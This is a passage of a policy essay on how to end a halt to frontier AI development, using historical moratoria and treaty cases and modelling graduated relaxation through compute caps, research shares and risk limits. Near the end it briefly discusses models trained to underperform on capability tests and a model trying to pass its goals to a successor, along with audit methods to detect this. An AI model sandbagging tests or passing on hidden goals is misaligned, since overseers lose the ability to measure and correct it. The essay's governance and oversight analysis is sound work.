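In 1969 US officials cut funding for readiness to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and accepted that a restart would take longer. In 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" because readiness was expensive and underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important. In 1993 Congress barred all spending on it. The United States had maintained some ability to resume for 30 years without using it, which is evidence that a party can prepare for the collapse of a restraint and still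 observe it. However, rivals may be unable to tell whether a laboratory is staying ready in case someone else breaks a halt or planning to start the race itself.

### Battleships after 1936

The naval treaties had a fixed end date, unlike the moratorium. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy and largely stopped them from building battleships for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended this pause for the three largest navies to the end of 1936. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so everyone knew when its limits would lapse.

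The three largest navies used the time to prepare. Britain settled on a new design in 1935 and ordered two ships in July 1936. Shipyards laid the keels of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day it was legal to do so. Britain had started three more ships of the class by the end of July 1937. Japan began designing what became the *Yamato* in 1934. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty limit of 35,000. Japan laid its keel in November 1937, a week after the United States started its first new battleship.

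The end of the interwar naval treaties is the clearest precedent for a restart race with a known date. The preparation was mostly legal because the treaties limited ships, not drawings. Preparing early was also risky. Britain had chosen 14-inch guns in the hope that all the powers would accept that limit in a new agreement, but Japan refused. The United States was further behind and could still switch to 16-inch guns, while switching would have delayed the British ships too much. Similarly, a company that plans its first training run years before a halt ends might commit to methods that its rivals have since improved on.

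It is harder to say whether battleships returned to their earlier trend. The available figures for fleet tonnage mix warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves. They also poorly reflect technical progress, because governments spent whatever they could once war broke out in 1939. The sizes of individual ships are mixed evidence. *King George V* was smaller than *Hood*, which Britain had completed in 1920, while *Yamato* was far larger than any earlier battleship. Because of the holiday, Britain had also lost much of its capacity to make armour and gun mountings, and shortages of both slowed its rearmament. This supports Heninger's point that a restraint can shrink the suppliers that a fast restart depends on.

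Aircraft improved throughout the holiday, and by the early 1940s aircraft carriers had become more important than battleships. The United States then built many carriers, but mainly because it was at war with Japan. During an AI halt, too, the most important buildup may occur in something the rules don't restrict. If governments limit the size of training runs, for instance, developers may put their effort into running many smaller models together.

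### New START's stored warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one. It didn't limit warheads in storage, and each side kept more than a thousand strategic warheads in reserve. Many American missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold, so the military could add stored warheads without building anything new.

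Each country could roughly double its deployed force by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. That increase, about 0.3 orders of magnitude, is less than half the hardware overhang that three years of chip purchases at constant spending would create. Crews could arm bombers within days or weeks, but loading submarines would take months, and loading the full force of land-based missiles would probably take years.

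The reserve was a hedge against a Russian build-up or a fault in one type of warhead, so its existence does not prove that anyone was planning a race. In 2023, however, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing for expiry by getting ready to load some or all of the stored warheads.

The first responses to the treaty's expiry were restrained. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did too. When the treaty ended, President Donald Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, better agreement. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. These policy declarations are hard for outsiders to check. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty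 in 2023. Satellite photographs of missile silos don't show how many warheads each missile carries.

Still, unlike in 1937, a fixed end date and a large stored capacity did not produce an open race on the first day. One reason may be that an extra warhead adds little when each side can already destroy the other, whereas a developer who reaches a stronger AI first might gain a great deal. Another is that either side could answer a build-up from its own reserve, which made an early start less valuable. It is too soon to say whether the restraint will last, because less than a year has passed and a full reloading would take longer.

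### Two pauses in virology

Biologists have paused dangerous research where no military rivalry was involved. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or that terrorists might copy it. In January 2012 the two men and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such research.

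The pause lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over for countries that had set conditions for continuing the work. Scientists with American funding had to wait for the US government to finish its rules, which it did the next month. In August, after another strain, H7N9, had begun to infect people in China, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others proposed similar experiments on it. The field had kept its skills and its interest, but reviewers now examined such proposals before the government would pay for them, so the pause did not end in a rush of unrestricted work.

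The second pause was broader and longer. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 affected projects and later exempted some of them. The funding ban ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for research that could create a potential pandemic virus. By early 2019 the department had approved two projects, both on bird flu.

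Genetic sequencing and synthesis became cheaper and better during these three years, so the inputs did accumulate, but they could not cause a sudden jump while each project had to pass a slow review. This agrees with Stein-Perlman's point that rapid progress follows a limit only if the limit ends suddenly. It also supports Heninger's claim that temporary bans tend to last longer than planned and leave stricter rules behind, as scientists' restrictions on recombinant DNA did in the 1970s.

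The evidence is a weaker guide to competition. Only a few laboratories did this research, most depended on public grants, and none expected large profits. The 2014 pause did not bind foreign governments or privately funded laboratories. A review that can hold back a few grant applications might not restrain companies with billions of dollars at stake, especially if a rival country had no such review.

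### How far the likeness to AI goes

The cases differ from an AI halt in ways that affect preparation and speed separately.

| Restraint | Main parties | What rivals could observe | Commercial demand | Time from restart to first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Three governments | Large explosions, but not Soviet preparations | None | Days, for a party that had prepared |
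| Naval treaties | Five governments | Ships under construction | Almost none | About four years |
| New START | Two governments | Missiles and submarines, but not their loading | None | Days to years |
| Virology pauses | A few dozen researchers and one large funder | Grants and published papers | Little | Months |
| A halt to frontier AI | Several companies and at least two governments | Large data centres, but not most research on methods | Very large | Months |

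A navy had to pay for armour plate it couldn't use until the treaty ended, whereas AI chips can earn money during a halt. Commercial demand also gives many businesses and customers a reason to press for an early end to the halt, and the admirals and virologists could not count on that kind of support.

Battleships took so long to build that rivals had years of warning. One laid down in January 1937 entered service only at the end of 1940. A frontier training run takes months and may look from outside like a data centre serving customers. Governments that relied on seeing the first steps of an AI race would therefore have much less time to respond than the navies had. A secretive party can give very little warning, as the Soviet Union did before its nuclear tests of 1961.

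None of the four restrained technologies could be used to develop better versions of itself. AI models already help to build their successors, so an early lead after a halt could grow in a way that was not possible with battleships in 1937 or nuclear bombs in 1961. The historical cases are therefore better evidence about whether rivals prepare for a restart than about how fast AI developers would advance after one.

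## Lifting a halt in steps

After the virology pauses, reviewers let dangerous experiments resume one project at a time. A government could end a halt to AI development in a similar way, by gradually raising the limits on developers. This approach, called graduated relaxation, is meant to let developers use only part of their stored chips and methods at each step, and to avoid giving rivals a single day when everything becomes legal.

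At the latest growth rate, a three-year halt would leave developers with 18 times as many chips. If they may use all of them at once, research restarts at about 4.2 times its old speed under Gan's catch-up law. If the government instead releases the chips in six steps, each step multiplies the permitted compute by about 1.6 and the speed of research by about 1.3. New chips would keep arriving between steps, so a real schedule would need more steps or longer gaps.

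In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman advised anyone designing a ceiling on training compute to think about when it will end and what will follow. He preferred safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a ceiling that rises gradually, to a ceiling that simply ends. He did not say how fast the ceiling should rise or what should decide the timing.

### Calendar, condition or measured risk

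A government can tie each step to a date, a condition or an estimate of the danger, and the choice determines what inspectors must observe.

| What decides the next step | Example | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The ceiling on training operations rises by a set amount each year | The size of every large training run |
| Calendar | The share of compute for capability research rises each year | How much compute a company has, and the purpose of each job |
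| Condition | The ceiling rises once the newest models pass published safety tests | The results, and whether anyone distorted them |
| Measured risk | Developers may advance while the estimated risk stays below 1% a month | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to check. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure computing resources by examining operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. These measurements show how much computing a site can do, but not whether a job serves a customer or improves the next model. Inspectors would need to know that to check a limit on the share of computing used for research. A risk limit depends on forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet.

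Conditions can also move the limits back down. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crosses one, the government would encourage it to move resources from that research to other uses, such as serving customers. During a restart, a similar rule could reverse a step that turned out badly, but the government would need to keep the means to enforce it. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt development on demand, and they want governments to build it in advance.

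If the government fixes a timetable of compute shares in advance, Gan shows, developers reach each milestone on the same date whether safety research succeeds or fails, but the amount of risk varies. If the government caps the risk instead, the dates vary. Gan's example cap, about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as in his main scenario, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

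A government may want to promise both a maximum risk and a latest date, for example because a foreign rival is a year behind. In Gan's scenario, no policy can meet both limits if the productivity of safety research is below 57% of its main value. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a government that announces both a risk limit and a timetable should say in advance which one it will relax if it can't meet both.

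### The replay rule

How tight must the limits be on the first day? Gan answers this for a government that wants developers to resume at their old pace. The company has more compute than before the halt, so it must give capability research a smaller share:

share after the halt = share before the halt ÷ growth of total compute during the halt

In Gan's scenario, the company uses half its compute for research before the halt, and its total compute quadruples in a year. After a one-year halt, it needs only one eighth of its compute to repeat the old path. It keeps to that share afterwards, in what Gan calls a replay, so its research compute grows from the old starting point at the old rate and it reaches every milestone exactly a year late.

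The table extends his formula to longer halts and adds the latest measured growth rate of the world's stock of chips.

| Length of halt | Share for research if compute quadruples each year | Share if compute grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 19% |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 years | 0.8% | 2.8% |

If chip buyers kept spending at only last year's level during a three-year halt, the stock would grow about fivefold and the share would be 10%. Better methods lower the share. If researchers learned during the halt to get three times as much from each chip, the government would have to divide every figure in the table by three.

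Small shares are hard to verify. Suppose auditors misclassify 2% of a company's compute, and all of it goes to capability research beyond what the rule allows. After a one-year halt, the company has 16% more research compute than allowed, and by Gan's formula its research goes about 8% faster. After a three-year halt with compute quadrupling each year, the same error gives it 3.6 times the permitted amount, and research goes nearly twice as fast.

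Errors of that size seem likely. In Larsen and Dean's example of how a company uses its compute, 7% is idle at any time because chips are broken, held in reserve or newly installed. That is about nine times the 0.8% allowance. Safety research done in good faith could also exceed the allowance. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of a company's compute to published safety work advances capability as much as devoting another 5% to capability research.

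Larsen and Dean propose a way to audit the shares. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the model and the time taken. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capability, and an independent auditor would check the published totals. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their system might well be accurate enough to enforce a cap of 15%, or the 12.5% that follows a one-year halt, but a cap of 0.8% would be much harder to enforce.

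A government could avoid some of this difficulty by confining capability research to a few named data centres and modifying the others so that they could only run finished models. Inspectors would then check that research stayed at the named sites instead of classifying millions of jobs. They would still have to catch a company that used a small part of its customer-serving capacity for research, since after a long halt that would be enough computing power.

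The restart is unfinished while the low share is in force. If the government removed a 0.8% cap all at once, research compute would jump 64-fold, which is the original overhang. Raising the share from 0.8% back to one half takes six doublings, or six years at one doubling a year. During those years, research speed at a given level of capability would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of twofold. The problem does not arise in Gan's scenario, because developers finish the takeoff 18 months into the replay and he assumes that the danger then ends.

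His figures also give a rough estimate of how much a slow restart reduces the risk. The 12-month halt described earlier, in which capability compute moves to safety research, leaves a 20% probability of catastrophe if developers then return to their usual half. If they replay the old path instead, the probability is 15%. The two halts start six weeks apart, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the benefit clearly comes from what researchers learn during the halt. In the model, the danger of progress is proportional to its speed. If danger rises faster than that, a slow restart reduces the risk by more than these figures show.

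The replay also leaves spare compute. If all compute goes to safety research during a one-year halt and the spare compute stays there afterwards, the probability in the main scenario falls to 2%, compared with 9% if customers get most of the spare compute after the halt. Under the safer version, customers lose 13% of the value of their AI services over five years, rather than 4.7%, and have no service for the first 30 months. Companies would very likely fight such a rule, so the version that serves customers is more realistic.

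### A fixed ceiling rises by itself

Governments could instead limit the number of operations in a training run, as many proposals would. As training methods improve, the same limit allows more capable models.

The speed of this loosening is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The calculation here uses threefold, a cautious rate close to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues found for language models. *The Price of Progress* also finds a rate of about threefold, but for the cost of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

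Suppose a government sets the ceiling at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest known run. The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a run at that ceiling using later methods, and how far the government would have to lower the ceiling to keep capability where it is. The last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to finish a run at the lowered ceiling in 90 days, if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

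| Years after the halt begins | Worth of a run at the fixed ceiling | Ceiling that holds capability still | Chips for a 90-day run at the lowered ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 700 |

A fixed ceiling is therefore already a gradual relaxation, at a pace set by researchers instead of the government. The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. Under a fixed ceiling, it would still grow threefold a year, which is about 40% of the old pace measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling doubled every year, effective compute would grow at about two thirds of the old pace. A government that wanted half the old pace could raise the ceiling by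 only 29% a year.

These figures are too high if researchers need large runs to get most of the benefit of new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found for network designs. They are too low if Epoch AI's best guess is right. With tenfold progress each year, the ceiling would have to be 5 × 10²³ after three years, which about 160 chips could reach in 90 days. A government can't know the rate in advance, so it would have to keep testing new models at the ceiling and adjusting the ceiling in response.

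In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any AI system and lower the cap over the coming years to offset more efficient algorithms. They would also track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was not planning for a restart, but his falling cap is the baseline for any schedule to lift a halt gradually, because a government first has to know what limit would keep the halt in place.

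Lowering the ceiling makes it harder to enforce. Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post points out that inspectors can monitor runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than runs above 10²⁰, and that monitoring gets harder as total compute grows. Very few owners have 160,000 advanced chips in one place, but thousands could soon have 700. A falling ceiling may therefore work for a few years and then fail, so a government has reason to use the early years well and to combine the ceiling with limits on research shares.

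### The 2026 tools as stages of a restart

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four tools for slowing American AI companies. It intended them for a country still developing AI, and suggested that the government start with the simplest and move to better but more difficult ones. A restart could follow the same order, since the simplest tool is a complete stop.

The project considers that stop, in which all compute serves outside customers, a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

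**Compute shares.** At the next stage, each company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The company would publish the code and results of its safety research, with some exceptions, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. It would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the benefits too. The project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the system seemed to be working.

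Whether the 5% rule for capability research is strict depends on how long the halt lasted. The table compares research speed under the rule with research speed before the halt, using Gan's square-root law and his starting share of one half.

| Length of halt | Speed if compute quadruples each year | Speed if compute grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6× | 0.5× |
| 2 years | 1.3× | 0.8× |
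| 3 years | 2.5× | 1.3× |

After a one-year halt, the rule slows developers to about half their previous speed. After three years, the same percentages let them go faster than before the halt, and spillovers from safety research would increase their speed further. A law that fixed these percentages would therefore be too loose when the overhang was largest. The project proposes that the government regularly measure capability and adjust the percentages, which would correct the error if the government acted quickly.

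**Older models for research.** Instead of shares, the government could require companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it to help with AI research. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. The rule would restrain developers most when their models are improving fastest, and the public might get to use each new model before its maker could use it for research.

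After a long halt, though, this rule would have no effect at first. Every existing model would already be more than nine months old, so developers could use the best of them for research from the first day. The lag would begin to matter only when they finished a new model, so it suits a later stage of the restart, after shares have controlled the first burst. The project recommends using shares or a lag, not both, so the government would switch from shares to the lag.

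Gan's comparisons suggest caution about the switch. In ten versions of his model, compute shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the effect of a lag ranged from lowering it by 36 points to raising it by 12. A lag adds most of its delay late in the takeoff, when developers already have dangerous models. The extra time therefore helps only if researchers use it very productively or if danger continues afterwards.

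At the last stage, the government would cap each company's monthly risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk. A company could then advance faster by making its work safer. If the company caught a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, the cap would give the company a reason to stop using that model, which a rule about compute shares doesn't do.

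The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the example limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. The limit also depends on assessors who can estimate such risks, and the project warns that companies will press them to find little risk. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. Reaching this stage before good assessors exist could be worse than keeping cruder limits.

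### A speed limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses a model of a regulator and a firm to analyse whether it is better to fix the steps in advance or decide each one as evidence arrives. The firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it cannot undo that scaling. People learn about the technology by using it at a larger scale and also as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm or gain more from success than society does.

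A small example with invented numbers shows why steps can help. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good and is otherwise bad. Over two years, each unit brings society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is good and a loss of 3 a year if it is bad. A firm can build up to ten units, and it takes at least two in the first year to find out whether the technology is good or bad.

| Units in the first year | Expected value to society over two years |
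|---|---|
| 0, then 10 | 2.0 |
| 2, then 10 if the technology is good | 7.2 |
| 5, then 10 if the technology is good | 6.0 |
| 10 at once | 4.0 |

The small first step does best here, because nobody learns anything from a complete stop, and a full launch exposes society to the whole loss if the technology is bad. A firm that counts only half of the harm would still prefer to build all ten units at once, because its expected gain would be 10, compared with 8.4 from starting small. The regulator therefore has to impose the limit.

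Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule they call an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses everything it has learned so far to cap the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything.

They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path, which is exactly what the cap produces. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, society does at least as well, because a firm more eager than society would hold back only with good reason.

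They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that a regulator would never want to rewrite. That is, at every later point, no other rule for the remaining time would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. A fixed timetable lacks this property because a government would want to postpone the next step after an alarming test result. Developers therefore have reason to doubt the published dates and to lobby over them.

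The model's result holds even though the firm can move up to a new cap at once, because the cap controls how far it can go. A stock of unused chips therefore adds no danger while the cap is in force. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see the level of the technology and enforce the cap. Their model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover races between firms or a foreign rival catching up. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

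### Recombinant DNA after 1976

The United States eased its limits on recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, as evidence came in. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California ended that moratorium in February 1975, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines sorted experiments by their supposed danger, required one of four levels of containment and prohibited some experiments.

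The agency then relaxed the rules several times. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some kinds of experiments and lowered the containment required for many others. In 1980 the agency moved most work with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* to the lowest containment level, and in 1982 it dropped the outright prohibitions. New evidence supported these steps. For example, researchers had found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

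No sudden jump followed any of the revisions, but lifting the restrictions in steps did not prevent racing. In the late 1970s several teams competed to make human insulin in bacteria. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that the agency had not yet certified. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work to a British military laboratory because the rules required the highest level of containment for the human gene. Genentech, which won the race, built the gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

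This suggests that AI developers will look for a less strict country or an unregulated method whenever the next permitted step seems too slow. The case is also more favourable than an AI restart would be, because the danger turned out to be smaller than biologists had feared and nearly every new finding justified another relaxation. The case doesn't show that a government would keep its limits if the evidence became worse while companies were waiting for permission to continue.

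### Whether steps only multiply the races

Every step creates a new date to prepare for, but dividing the prize among steps reduces the gain from preparing for each one. In the earlier game, preparing costs 10 and raises the chance of winning a prize of 100 by 25 percentage points. If the government divides that prize into five steps worth 20 each, preparing for one step brings an expected gain of 5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5.

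A preparation that stays useful through all five steps still brings 25 in total for a cost of 10. Lifting the halt in steps therefore discourages short-lived preparations more than durable ones such as data centres, as does a likely renewal of the halt. To discourage durable preparations too, the government has to make an early start less valuable. A low cap does this, because a developer that reaches the cap first gains little if its rivals reach it a few weeks later.

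However, while rivals wait at the same cap, those behind catch up with the leaders. Stein-Perlman noted in the AI Impacts post that a cap on training compute uses up the leaders' advantage and increases the number of serious competitors. Each step could therefore begin with more competitors than the last, and the later steps, which involve the most dangerous models, would have the most.

Making a step depend on a test gives developers a reason to game it. If the government tightens limits when models become too capable, a company may train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deception. It also suggests keeping some tests private. These methods may work against a company that is hiding what its model can do, but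 they are less useful against one that has optimised its model to pass a safety test without making it safer, because the model really does pass.

### Textile quotas and the cliff of 2005

A schedule can also fail because it leaves the difficult part until the end. From 1974, rich countries used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing. In 1995, members of the World Trade Organization agreed to end this system over ten years. That year, each importing country had to free products that made up 16% of its 1990 import volume, followed by another 17% in 1998 and 18% in 2002. The remaining 49% would follow on 1 January 2005.

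Half of the trade was officially free before the last step, but importing governments chose which products to free first, and they mostly chose ones that the quotas did not really restrict. The United States and the European Union kept the restrictive quotas until the end. China joined the organisation in 2001, and its manufacturers had years to prepare for the announced end date.

Imports from China surged as soon as the quotas ended. American imports of Chinese cotton trousers rose more than tenfold in the first quarter of 2005 compared with a year earlier. Much of the increase replaced goods from other countries, so total imports rose far less. Europe still agreed on new limits with China in June, and the United States did so in November. Between the two agreements, tens of millions of garments piled up in European ports. The new limits lasted until the end of 2007 in Europe and 2008 in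 the United States.

An AI restart could go wrong in the same way if its early steps permitted only what developers did not need. Raising a ceiling from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations changes nothing if nobody can yet afford a run of 10²⁷. If the same law removes all limits on research in its final year, it works in practice like a law with a single expiry date. Measuring each step by how much faster it would let developers advance, as in the replay calculations, would reveal this problem. Governments could reimpose quotas on shirts within months and lose little, but they could not take back the methods and models developers had produced after a bad final step.

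### Whether anyone would take the first step

The opposite failure is a halt that never ends, and one critic argued in 2023 that the overhang could itself cause this. The longer a halt lasts, the larger the jump that would follow, and since everyone can foresee the jump, governments may keep renewing the halt or lift it only very slowly. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions without a predictable end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. His examples included Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out.

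Lifting a halt in steps is a partial answer, because a government that fears a jump can permit a small step instead, but it may work less well after a long halt. Under the replay rule, capability research would restart with less than 1% of compute, and a voter who believes that any restart is dangerous has little reason to accept even that. The critic also considered a very slow lifting almost the same as an indefinite ban. People who expect catastrophe from advanced AI, such as Barnett and Scher, would not regard that outcome as a failure.

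The halt might fail even if a government refuses to lift it. The 2023 critic expected that people would eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around a million dollars at the time, and that only very intrusive policing could stop them. The falling ceiling in the earlier table comes close to that number after five years. A government that keeps postponing the first step could therefore lose control of the halt, and developers could then use all the stored chips and methods at once.
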